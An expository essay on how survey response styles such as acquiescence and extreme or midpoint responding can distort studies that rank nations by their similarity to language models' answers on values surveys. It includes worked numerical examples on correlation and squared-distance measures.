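# Survey response styles across cultures and the comparison of language models with nations

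## Response styles and how models are compared with nations

A response style is a tendency to use an answer scale in a certain way whatever the question is about. Some people agree with most statements, some choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" whenever they can, and some stay in the middle. Survey researchers have worried since at least the 1950s that these habits distort their results. The problem is worse when they compare countries, because people from different cultures may use the same scale differently.

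Researchers now give values surveys that people in many countries have already answered to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and report which nations' answers are closest to each model's. Closeness, which many papers call alignment, is how similar a model's answers are to a population's on some stated measure.

Suppose a survey has forty questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and most people in one country choose 3 most of the time. Perhaps they hold moderate opinions, or perhaps they think it rude to be emphatic with an interviewer. If a language model also answers 3 to most of the questions, the two will be close on most measures, and a study may report that the model shares that country's values. It may share them, but the closeness is no evidence about values if the model would have answered 3 regardless of what the questions were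 about.

The case is not far-fetched. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from a European survey to ten commercial models and found that Mistral Large and a version of Claude Opus tended to answer near the middle of the scale. (Their main text names version 4.7 of Claude Opus, their appendix version 4.6.)

### The surveys and the map

Most of these comparisons take their human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people about religion, politics, family and work since 1981. It has covered more than 90 countries, according to the European University Institute's data guide, *World Values Survey*. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the seventh wave, which recent studies use, collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. The paper attributes the survey's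 popularity to its nationally representative samples, standard multiple-choice format and broad range of topics. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was scheduled to run until 2026.

The WVS is so widely used that, as Wightman and colleagues point out, the training text of current models very likely includes both its questions and its published results. They instead used the European Social Survey (ESS), which has run since 2002. Its eleventh wave covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one of its questions come from a short form of a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each describes a person, such as one who thinks it is important to be rich, and respondents say how much they are like that person.

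Both surveys rely heavily on Likert scales, which are ordered rows of options, typically running from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Researchers code the options as whole numbers. The ESS has scales of 1 to 5, 1 to 6 and 0 to 10, and many WVS questions run from 1 to 10.

Some studies condense the answers further and place the model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart of the world's societies that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from WVS data. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes one axis as running from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, family ties) to secular-rational ones, and the other as running from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as equality and a say in decisions. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large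 Language Models* (2026), researchers calculate the coordinates from ten WVS indicators, including happiness, trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Factor analysis, a technique that reduces many related answers to a few underlying scores, turns the ten indicators into two scores per person. Averaging each score within a country gives the country's position on the map.

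### From question to ranking

Researchers differ in which survey questions they use to compare models with nations. Wightman and colleagues used all 47 ESS questions on values and opinions that were not specific to one country. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, selected 55 of 353 WVS questions, giving priority to those on which nations disagree most, because a question with the same answer everywhere cannot show which cultures a model resembles. This is sensible, but it means the results describe the model only on divisive topics.

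The questions need rewording for models, since people answered them in an interview, often with a card of options in front of them. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), an ESS study, replaced the card with a written list and told the model to select exactly one option. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often.

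A researcher must also decide whose answers the prompt should ask for. Some prompts ask the model to reply as a person from a named country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested such prompts on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, using 101 WVS questions, to see whether naming a country moves the answers towards that country's. Such prompts mostly test imitation. The claims at issue here, about which nation a model resembles, usually rest on prompts that name no country.

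Researchers must then turn the replies into numbers. Pourdavood asked Claude Sonnet 4 each question five times and told it to return only an option or a number. Software identified a position in 233 of the 275 replies, classed 41 as refusals, and could not interpret the remaining one. It counted any reply longer than 150 characters as a refusal. Wightman and colleagues asked each question twenty times, in English, and kept each model's most frequent answer. Refusals ranged from 0.8% of replies for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models on the same questions, they dropped eight that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions. The comparison therefore covers only questions that every model answered at least once, which may not be a fair sample of the survey.

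Researchers then measure how close the model's numerical answers are to each country's average answers, or to the full distribution of answers in each country. There is no agreed method for this. Libovický tabulated 25 studies that gave standardized surveys to language models. Nine of them used the WVS, and the number of replies per question ranged from one to a hundred. Sixteen of the 25 entries name a measure of comparison, and there are eight kinds of measure among them.

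| Measure | Studies | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | How often the model's option matches the human reference answer |
| Mean squared difference | 3 | The gap between the two answers, with large gaps weighing more |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | How far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other |
| Absolute (L1) difference | 2 | The plain gap between the two answers |
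| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1 | How poorly one distribution stands in for the other, ignoring the order of the options |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1 | A related quantity that treats both distributions alike |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | Whether the same questions draw high and low answers from both |
| Fixation index | 1 | How much of the variation lies between two groups and not within them |

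The choice of measure affects how much response style influences the comparison. If a respondent's habits raise every answer by one point, the Pearson correlation with a country's answers stays the same, but the mean squared difference changes. Two researchers who apply different measures from this table to the same replies could therefore disagree about which country is nearest.

The last step is to rank countries by their similarity to the model. Pourdavood used correlation and found Claude closest to Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), with the United States fourteenth at 0.77 and Libya last at 0.28. The 95% interval for Germany runs from 0.77 to 0.92, so the exact order near the top means little, but the gap between top and bottom is clear. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five of OpenAI's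 GPT models with national survey data and found all of them closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Mohammad Atari and colleagues, whose work IT Brief New Zealand described for general readers, treated the model as another country alongside the averages of 65 real ones.

Some rankings of nations by closeness to language models depend on small differences. On average across the ten models that Wightman and colleagues studied, Sweden was closest and Bulgaria furthest away, but the gap between them was only about 0.09 on a measure from 0 to 1. A fairly small difference in how Swedes and Bulgarians use the response scale could account for a good part of that gap.

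### Measuring the three styles

Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas list eight response styles in *Response Styles in Survey Research*. Three of them matter most in comparisons between nations, and each has an index simple enough to compute by hand.

A survey might include six statements about obedience to authority, three in favour and three against, each answered on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A respondent gives 5, 4 and 3 to the statements in favour, and 4, 3 and 5 to those against.

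Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Measuring it requires a balanced set of items, in which about half the statements favour a value and half oppose it. To score obedience on a five-point scale, a researcher would normally reverse the answers to the statements against it, so that 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. The acquiescence index is the mean of the answers before that reversal. Someone without the tendency should average about 3, because an opinion that raises the answers to one half of the set lowers the answers to the other half. For example, a respondent might answer 5, 4 and 3 to three statements favouring obedience, and 4, 3 and 5 to three opposing it. The mean of these answers is 4, a full point towards agreement. After reversal the mean is 3, which is neutral on obedience, although the three favourable statements alone, with a mean of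 4, would have suggested a supporter.

Extreme responding is the tendency to choose the endpoints of a scale regardless of content. Its index is the share of answers at either endpoint. Here two of the six answers are 5 and none is 1, so the index is one third. Midpoint responding is the tendency to choose the middle of the scale regardless of content. Two of the six answers are 3, so its index is also one third.

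A person who answers only 2 or 4 on a five-point scale scores zero on both extreme and midpoint responding, so a low score on one does not imply a high score on the other. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, nevertheless describe the two as ends of a single style.

The indices need care when applied to real surveys. On the ESS agreement items, 1 means "agree strongly", so acquiescence lowers the average. Schwartz's six-option items and scales from 1 to 10 have no midpoint, so a respondent who wants the middle has to pick one of the two central options, and a count of exact midpoints will miss that choice. Six answers are also far too few to judge a respondent's style. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend at least five items for each style in an ordinary study, and 10 to 14 when the styles are the subject of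 the study.

### When every item points the same way

Fischer and colleagues note that acquiescence and extreme responding cannot be separated if all the items point in the same direction. For example, a respondent who answers 5, the top of the scale, to four statements in favour of obedience might agree with everything, might mildly favour obedience but always choose an endpoint, or might believe in obedience very strongly. In all three cases, the mean is 5 and every answer is at an endpoint.

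A researcher can add four statements against obedience. The person who agrees with everything answers 5 to these too, which gives a mean of 5 before reversal and a neutral 3 after it. The mild supporter who uses endpoints answers 1, and the mean before reversal drops to 3. Balanced items therefore expose acquiescence, but they do not separate the mild supporter from the true believer, who also answers 1. A researcher needs questions on unrelated subjects to tell those two apart. Someone who chooses endpoints on obedience, holidays and brands of soap probably does so out of habit rather than strong feeling about all three.

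Real questionnaires balance only some of their items. The ESS has one balanced pair, a statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish and another that the respondent would feel ashamed of a gay family member. Schwartz's 21 items contain no such pairs. Each describes someone who holds a value or has a trait, never someone who rejects it, so a high rating on any item could come from the value or from a habit of answering "like me".

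### Style as a confound

A confound is a factor that varies with the thing a researcher wants to measure and could produce the result on its own. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas give an example from consumer research. In one data set, people who cared more about their health also scored higher on ethnocentrism, with a correlation of 0.28 that theory could not explain. The correlation fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for response styles, so nearly all of the apparent link had come from the way people filled in the form.

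Response styles can also distort comparisons of national averages. *Survey Response Styles Across Cultures* (2012), a handbook chapter, warns that readers may mistake group differences in response style for cultural differences or similarities. When a language model is compared with a nation, the risk is mistaking the effects of response style for cultural similarity. For scale use to explain a model's closeness to a country, countries must differ in their response styles, the model must have something like a response style of its own, and response style must be able to affect the measure of closeness.

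Researchers can interpret the resemblance between models and nations in four ways. The most direct is that models share the values of the nations they resemble, having learned those values from training text and from the people who shaped their behaviour. The second is that models and nations use the answer scale in similar ways, which can make their answers look alike even where their values differ. Some cross-cultural psychologists would object to separating values from response style, because they regard response style as part of culture and think that removing it discards some of what the survey was meant to measure. The most sceptical view is that a model's survey answers depend so heavily on the wording and format of the prompt that they reveal neither values nor a response style.

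## The view that models share the values of the nations they resemble

The simplest explanation for a model's closeness to Germany or Sweden is that its training gave it values that are common there. This doesn't require the model to hold values in the way a person does, only that it tend to favour certain positions, such as tolerance of minorities or opposition to military rule, whenever those subjects come up, whether or not the question has a response scale.

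### The studies behind the view

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large comparisons in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave a model built by their employer, Anthropic, 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the WVS and the rest from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question, they compared the probability the model assigned to each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. When the questions were asked in Russian, the model's answers were still not most similar to those of Russians.

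*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations, on 262 variables from the World Values Survey. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest from it. The paper also measured resemblance by correlating GPT's answers with each nation's averages. Resemblance fell with cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations in a published index of that distance, and rose with income per head (0.85). The populations GPT most resembles are usually called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

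Tao and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024) used only the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map but covered 107 countries. They measured the straight-line distance on the map between each model and each country. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Their prompts told the models to answer as "an average human being" or some variant of that, which makes its closeness to Finland more surprising, because Finnish values are not typical of people worldwide. The prompts also mean that the answers may show the models' picture of humanity rather than any values of their own.

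Later models show the same pattern. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell in the Catholic European part of the map. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a model in several languages about civic and moral matters and found that its answers agreed most closely with those of WEIRD countries.

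The view also has a plausible mechanism, which is that models absorb values from their training. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested had learned mostly from English text, and the people who rated its replies during training were mainly North Americans. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to answer as a citizen of various countries, in 21 pairings of country and language. The share of the world's websites in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy, and for 72% with the older GPT-4-turbo. This supports the mechanism only indirectly, because the study tested how well models imitate a country on request, and a model could know little about Ethiopia without having absorbed the values of Finland.

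### Claude on 55 divisive questions

The most detailed case for shared values comes from Pourdavood, who tested Claude Sonnet 4. The 55 WVS questions fall into six groups, with ten questions each on moral justifiability, religion, political authority and economic values, eight on tolerance, and seven on gender and family. Three questions never produced a usable answer and one of the 90 countries had too little data, so the correlations cover 52 questions and 89 countries. Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand have the highest correlations with the model. Great Britain, Northern Ireland and Sweden follow, all at 0.80 or a little above. Libya has the lowest correlation, just below Pakistan (0.29) and Myanmar (0.34).

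Pourdavood checked these answers in two ways. Removing the instruction that introduced the survey raised refusals from 15% of replies to 44%, but Claude's answers to the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction correlated at 0.98. Answers from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with Sonnet's at 0.96. The answers are therefore stable, but a response style could be just as stable, so these checks don't establish whether the answers reflect values or a response style.

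An American company's model could have learned its values from Americans even though the United States ranks only fourteenth. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States lies closer to the survival end of the cultural map than Australia and the Nordic countries do. A model that had learned the views of liberal Americans could easily resemble the average Dane more than the average American, and earlier work that Pourdavood cites did find models' opinions closest to those of liberal, college-educated Americans. The exact rank also deserves little weight, because the 95% interval for the United States (0.63 to 0.86) overlaps with Germany's. If this reading is right, the view should be amended slightly to say that the model shares the values of a kind of person more common in some nations than in others, and that it resembles a nation to the extent that such people live there.

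### Which way the answers point

Defenders of the view have three arguments that response style cannot explain these results. One is that Claude's answers vary with the content of the question, which response style ignores. On the scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), Claude gave 10 to homosexuality and to sex before marriage, and 1 to the death penalty and to parents beating their children. A respondent with a habit of choosing high numbers would have given high numbers to all four. A habit of choosing endpoints would explain why the answers are 1s and 10s, but not why homosexuality got a 10 and the death penalty a 1.

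Claude did not always choose endpoints, either. It gave 5 to prostitution and to casual sex, and 3 to suicide. (Pourdavood's summary, that Claude took the most or least permissive position available on every moral question, is therefore too strong.)

The eight tolerance questions provide less evidence than they seem to. Each asks whether the respondent would object to having some group as neighbours, and Claude gave the tolerant answer every time. Because the questions share a form, the tolerant answer is presumably always the same option, so a habit of picking that option would produce the same results. The other answers make this explanation unlikely, but the answers to these eight questions are still not independent pieces of evidence.

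The direction of answers is also not enough to rank nations by their similarity to a model. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses a measure based only on direction, which records for each topic the share of a population on the affirmative side of the middle. A 6 and a 10 on a ten-point scale then count the same, which removes the effect of extreme responding. Acquiescence still affects the results because it can move a lukewarm answer over the middle. On this measure, Claude would still be far from Libya. It would probably be hard to tell whether it was closer to Germany or to New Zealand, because those two countries fall on the same side of most of these questions and differ mainly in degree, which is what scale use affects.

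The argument also depends on the model's answers favoring one side. Claude Sonnet 4's answers did so on most of these questions. Wightman and colleagues found other models near the middle of the scale, where answers give much less indication of which side a model favors.

### What correlation protects against

The second argument is that Pourdavood's ranking and the main test in Atari and colleagues both use correlation, which is unaffected by any response habit that shifts all the answers equally. This protects those two results from such habits, but not the rankings by Durmus and colleagues or Tao and colleagues, who used other measures.

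Pourdavood's correlations may partly reflect the lengths of the WVS answer scales, which range from two options to eleven. Pourdavood describes standardising the answers for the cultural map and the cluster analysis, but mentions no such step for the correlations. Without it, differences in scale length can produce a correlation by themselves. Suppose two people answer one question on a scale of 1 to 2, one on a scale of 1 to 4, and two on scales of 1 to 10. The first person answers 1, 2, 7 and 7, and the second 2, 3, 4 and 4. They are on opposite sides of the middle on every question, yet their answers correlate at 0.95, because both gave higher numbers on the longer scales. A similar effect may explain why even Libya's correlation with Claude is positive, although the questions were chosen because nations disagree about them. It would raise the correlations for all countries, so it probably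 distorts their size more than their order.

Pourdavood also ranked the countries by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole distributions, and got nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94). The paper treats this as strong evidence that the ranking does not depend on the method. The agreement is reassuring, but the second measure behaves strangely here. On 40 of the 47 questions with more than one usable reply, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs. When one side of the comparison is a single repeated answer, the divergence depends on only one thing about a country, the share *p* of its people who gave that same answer:

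D = 1 − ½ [(1 + p) log₂(1 + p) − p log₂ p]

D is 0 if everyone in the country gave Claude's answer and 1 if nobody did. All other answers count the same, so if Claude answers 10, a person who answered 9 counts as no closer than a person who answered 1. When Claude's answer is an endpoint, every person who chose that endpoint brings the country closer to Claude, whether they chose it from conviction or from habit. So the second measure, which was supposed to confirm the first, can be affected by a habit of choosing endpoints, an influence that correlation partly removes.

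### Advice instead of ratings

The third argument is the best in principle. If Claude takes the same positions when it gives advice, where there is no response scale, then those positions cannot come from how it uses scales.

Pourdavood rewrote each of the 55 questions as a request for help. The question about homosexuality became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son has come out, and whose own parents want the son told that this is wrong. Claude answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of twelve countries the user claimed to be writing from, which made 715 replies. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the advice in each reply on the scale of the original WVS question. A human coder also rated 40 of the replies and never differed from Sonnet by more than one point.

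Naming a country hardly changed the advice. The average shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation, half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Pourdavood could compare the shifts with real national answers for 545 combinations of question and country. The coded position moved in 138 of them, and in 60% of those it moved towards the named country's answers.

This shows that Claude's advice is nearly the same for a user in Egypt and a user in Sweden, but not that the advice matches the ratings. Pourdavood gives no figure for how well the two agree and does not rank the nations by their closeness to the advice, a comparison that is necessary for the argument. Having a judge place the advice on a ten-point scale also reintroduced the problem of response style. The judge never placed advice above 9, although Claude's own ratings had often reached 10.

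Pourdavood also had the judge record how firmly each reply took a side. About 30% gave a clear recommendation, and 61% presented several views and leaned towards one. On gender and family, 80% gave a clear recommendation. On the moral questions, where Claude had given so many 1s and 10s, only 13% did, while 76% leaned towards one view, generally the permissive one. Advice to a worried parent calls for more tact than a survey answer does, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, the advice supports the direction of the ratings much better than their extremity.

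Other evidence does not depend on a rating scale. Atari and colleagues gave GPT sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two belonged together. People in WEIRD countries more often pair words by category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Response style can't explain this result, but the task measures a way of thinking rather than a value.

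Some survey questions ask for a choice between options instead of a rating. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, their model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The question has no midpoint or endpoints, and the model favored democracy, as most Americans did. One of the ten questions behind the cultural map likewise asks people to pick two goals out of four. Tao and colleagues report positions based on all ten questions combined, so their results do not show whether GPT resembles Finland as closely on the questions without a rating.

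### Is Claude beyond every human population?

Pourdavood says that Claude resembles northern Europe, but also concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. The paper lists ten examples. The last column below is a calculation of which whole-number answers would have fallen outside the range.

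| Question and scale | Claude's answer | Lowest and highest national average | Answers outside that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality (1–10) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 | 1, 10 |
| Sex before marriage (1–10) | 10 | 1.12 to 8.83 | 1, 9, 10 |
| Death penalty (1–10) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 | 1, 8 to 10 |
| Parents beating children (1–10) | 1 | 1.23 to 6.01 | 1, 7 to 10 |
| Income equality (1–10) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 | 1 to 4, 10 |
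| Women's equal rights (1–11) | 11 | 6.08 to 10.74 | 1 to 6, 11 |
| Army takeover (1–11) | 1 | 2.87 to 8.58 | 1, 2, 9 to 11 |
| Homosexual couples as parents (1–5) | 1 | 1.75 to 4.63 | 1, 5 |
| Men make better leaders (1–4) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 | 1, 4 |
| Drug addicts as neighbours (1–2) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 | 1, 2 |

Both ends of every scale lie outside the range of the 90 nations, so a respondent who chose one end of each scale by coin toss and repeated that answer five times would be "beyond" every nation on all ten questions.

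A national figure is an average over people who disagree, so it can reach 10 only if everybody answers 10. The highest average on homosexuality, 9.02, could come from a country where 80% of people answered 10, as Claude did, and the rest averaged about 5. The effect is clearest in the question about drug addicts, which has only two options. The average there is 1 plus the share of people who chose 2, so in the most tolerant country 64% of people gave Claude's answer. Claude is outside the range of national averages on this question only in the sense that each of those people is, as is anyone who always gives the same answer.

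The confidence intervals measure how consistently Claude repeats an answer, so they do not solve the problem of comparing one repeated answer with an average. Pourdavood computed them by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the five replies thousands of times and seeing how much the average varies. When all five replies are identical, the average never changes, so the interval has no width.

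Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging within a country is a simplifying assumption that hides a great deal of disagreement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted WVS respondents into five types according to their values and found that national profiles are mixtures of these types in varying proportions. A country's average may therefore describe hardly anyone who lives there.

On the summary score for self-expression values, Claude does exceed all 90 countries, but only just. It scores 1.881 and Denmark scores 1.869.

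Pourdavood suggests that Claude's endpoint answers come from its training rather than from a response style. Anthropic trained Claude with a constitution, a written set of principles, some of which favour the response that is least discriminatory or most supportive of equality. A model that applied such a rule consistently would choose the end of the scale. This explanation is reasonable, but Pourdavood also concedes that Claude may favour endpoints because it was prompted to select the option that best represents its view. The data cannot show which explanation is correct.

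Testing later models might show whether the rules in the 2023 constitution led earlier models to choose the endpoints of survey scales. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), those rules were short and rigid, while the current constitution favours broad values and good judgement. If the old rules produced the endpoint answers, models trained on the new document should choose endpoints less often. The version of Claude Opus that Wightman and colleagues tested did tend towards the middle, but on a different survey, and a new habit of choosing midpoints would produce the same result.

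Comparisons of whole distributions of answers, which don't rely on national averages, still support a narrower claim, that Claude's answers to a question vary far less than those of the people in any country. For example, Durmus and colleagues' model gave 1.35% to a strong economy. Abels and colleagues found the same lack of variety in newer models, even when they asked the models to simulate many people.

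Claude's combination of answers may also be rare among individuals. Many people would give any one of the answers, but perhaps few would give nearly all of them. Atari and colleagues found some sign of this in GPT, which resembled WEIRD nations overall but was an outlier among the nations on two of the main dimensions of their data. To test this properly for Claude, a researcher would have to search the individual WVS records for people who answered as Claude did and count them in each country.

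## The view that shared use of the answer scale can produce the resemblance

On several of the usual measures, a model can score closer to a nation it disagrees with than to one whose opinions it shares. This happens when the model uses the answer scale as people in the first nation do and people in the second use it differently. Arithmetic is enough to show that this is possible and roughly how large the differences in response style would have to be, but checking whether it has happened in a published ranking requires data.

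### Four questions and two countries

The example below uses four statements like those in the ESS: the government should reduce differences in income, obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, gay couples should have the right to adopt, and men should protect women. Respondents answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The figures are hypothetical averages, over repeated runs for the model and over people for the two countries.

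| | Income | Obedience | Adoption | Protection | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Country E | 4.6 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Country M | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.4 |

The model's answers lean towards redistribution and gay adoption, and against obedience and male protection. Country E's answers lean the same way on all four, but much more strongly. Country M's answers lean the same way as the model's on redistribution and obedience, but the opposite way on adoption and protection. The country whose opinions the model shares is surely E.

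The model's correlation is 1 with E and 0 with M, but the mean squared difference ranks M as closer. The model is 1.1 points from E on every question, which gives a mean squared difference of 1.21. It is 0.1 points from M on two questions and 0.9 on the other two, which gives 0.41, about a third as large.

A model this moderate is realistic. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini chose an endpoint for 2.4% of its answers, while people did so for 27%.

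### Elevation, scatter and shape

To see where the 1.21 and the 0.41 come from, write xᵢ for the model's answer to question i, yᵢ for the country's average answer, and n for the number of questions. The mean squared difference is

D² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each answer equals the respondent's overall mean plus a deviation from it, so xᵢ = x̄ + uᵢ and yᵢ = ȳ + vᵢ. The difference between the two answers is then (x̄ − ȳ) + (uᵢ − vᵢ). Squaring this produces a cross-term, 2(x̄ − ȳ)(uᵢ − vᵢ), which disappears in the average because deviations from a mean add up to zero. That leaves

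D² = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

Let s and t be the standard deviations of the model's and the country's answers across the questions, and r the correlation between them. The remaining sum, divided by n, is s² + t² − 2str. Since s² + t² equals (s − t)² + 2st, the whole becomes

D² = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (s − t)² + 2st(1 − r)

Psychologists call the mean of a set of answers its elevation, the spread across questions its scatter, and the pattern of high and low answers its shape. The terms come from a 1953 article by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, which followed their technical report *Similarity between persons and related problems of profile analysis* (1952). Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, credits Raymond Cattell with dividing a profile into level, scatter and shape earlier, in 1949.

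In the example, elevation contributes nothing because all three means are 3. For the same reason, within-person centring (subtracting a respondent's mean from each of that respondent's answers) would leave both distances unchanged. The 1.21 for country E comes entirely from scatter, (1.6 − 0.5)². For country M, scatter contributes 0.01 and shape contributes 0.40 (2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1).

The shape term multiplies the disagreement by both spreads, so disagreement adds little to the distance for a country whose averages stay near the middle. A country that averaged exactly 3 on all four questions would favor neither side, yet at 0.25 it would be closer to the model than either E or M. A country that matched the model's pattern perfectly would be farther from the model than M is once its own spread passed 1.14, which means averages of about 4.1 and 1.9.

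Legree, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the Validity of Rating-Based Tests*, derived the general rule while studying tests for the US Army that score people by the distance between their ratings and a key. For a given correlation with the key, the distance is smallest when the respondent's spread equals the key's spread multiplied by that correlation. Someone whose pattern matches the key poorly therefore does best by staying near the middle. Legree and colleagues connect this with earlier demonstrations that low scorers can improve their results by avoiding extreme answers. A language model that matches no nation's pattern very well would likewise get closer to all of them by staying near the middle.

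Models that favour endpoints shift the ranking the other way, towards countries whose answers are more spread out. Suppose half of a model's answers are 1 and the other half are 5, so that its spread is 2. A country with a spread of 0.3 whose answers correlate with the model's at 0.7 is at a squared distance of 3.25. A country with a spread of 1.0 is closer, at 3.00, even though its correlation is only 0.5.

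Acquiescence affects the squared distance through elevation, the average level of the answers. If the model in the table agreed half a point more with everything, its answers would be 4, 3, 4 and 3. A country with the same pattern but more ready to disagree might average 3.1, 2.1, 3.1 and 2.1, a squared distance of 0.81. A country averaging 4, 3, 3 and 4 has a correlation of zero with the model, but its squared distance is only 0.50 because it agrees as readily as the model does.

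Legree and colleagues illustrate the conflict with three profiles of ratings on a nine-point scale. One respondent's ratings correlate with the key at 0.98 but are 1.92 points away from it on average, because they are all too high. Another respondent's ratings correlate with the key at only 0.43 but are 1.48 points away, so this respondent gets the better distance score despite matching the key's pattern less closely. In real data from 644 army officers, the gap in elevation, the scatter and the shape together predicted the distance scores almost completely, with multiple correlations above 0.93 on all three tests. Squared and absolute distances also correlated with each other above 0.97, so switching between them would not have removed the influence of scale use.

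### Conviction or habit

Squared distance can still be a good measure in other settings. *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* splits it into the same three terms and recommends it over correlation and regression for checking a simulation against measurements. If a simulation is always two degrees too warm, for example, correlation would miss the error. But unlike a degree, which is a fixed unit, "agree strongly" may mean more in one country than in another.

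Country E shows how much the use of the answer scale can affect the distance from the model. Suppose 90% of its people agree that gay couples should have the right to adopt, 10% disagree, and everyone chooses an endpoint. The average is 4.6. If they held the same opinions but answered 4 and 2 instead of 5 and 1, the average would be 3.8. With the same change on all four questions, E's averages would be 3.8, 2.2, 3.8 and 2.2, and its squared distance from the model would fall from 1.21 to 0.09. E would then be far closer to the model than M.

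A defender of the shared-values view can reply that the people of E may choose 5 because they are strongly egalitarian, while the model is only mildly so. The distance between them would then be a real difference of opinion. That is quite possible, but D² is 1.21 either way, so a researcher who wants to interpret it as a difference in values needs separate evidence about why E's answers are so spread out.

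Elevation and scatter may also be more than noise. On two of the three tests that Legree and colleagues gave to the officers, the average height of an officer's ratings predicted plans to stay in the army better than any other component. Warrington (1953), in *The Comparative Efficiency of Three Test Designs for Measuring Similarity Between Persons*, reports an early warning from Cronbach and Gleser that a test design can lose information by forcing everyone to have the same mean and spread.

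### When a divided country looks moderate

National averages can also hide extreme responding. If half the people in a country answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is 3. A model that answers 3 matches that average, although it is two points from every person's answer. A researcher who looked only at the averages would call both the model and the country moderate.

If people choose 1 and 5 instead of 2 and 4, the national average is twice as far from the midpoint of 3. With 90% in favour it moves from 3.8 to 4.6, with 60% in favour it moves from 3.2 to 3.4, and with an even split it stays at 3. Extreme responding therefore shifts the average more when respondents agree more with one another. Country M's 3.4 is just as ambiguous, since it could come from a 70–30 split in favour in a country that uses 4 and 2, or a 60–40 split in one that uses 5 and 1.

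Wightman and colleagues compared the model with individual people, which avoids this problem but creates another. For each person and question, they divided the absolute difference between the person's answer and the model's by the size of the scale, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged these scores over questions and then over people.

The effect of the spread of opinion is easiest to see with squared differences. Let a be the model's fixed answer to one question, and let X be the answer of a person drawn at random from a country with mean μ and variance σ². Write X − a as (X − μ) + (μ − a). When this is squared and averaged over people, the cross-term again disappears, because X − μ averages zero, and

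E[(X − a)²] = (a − μ)² + σ²

The variance σ² doesn't depend on the model, so if two countries have the same average answer, the one with more spread-out answers is further from every possible model. Suppose opinion is evenly split in both countries, but people answer 2 or 4 in one and 1 or 5 in the other. The variances are 1 and 4, so the second country's expected squared distance is greater by 3, whatever the model answers.

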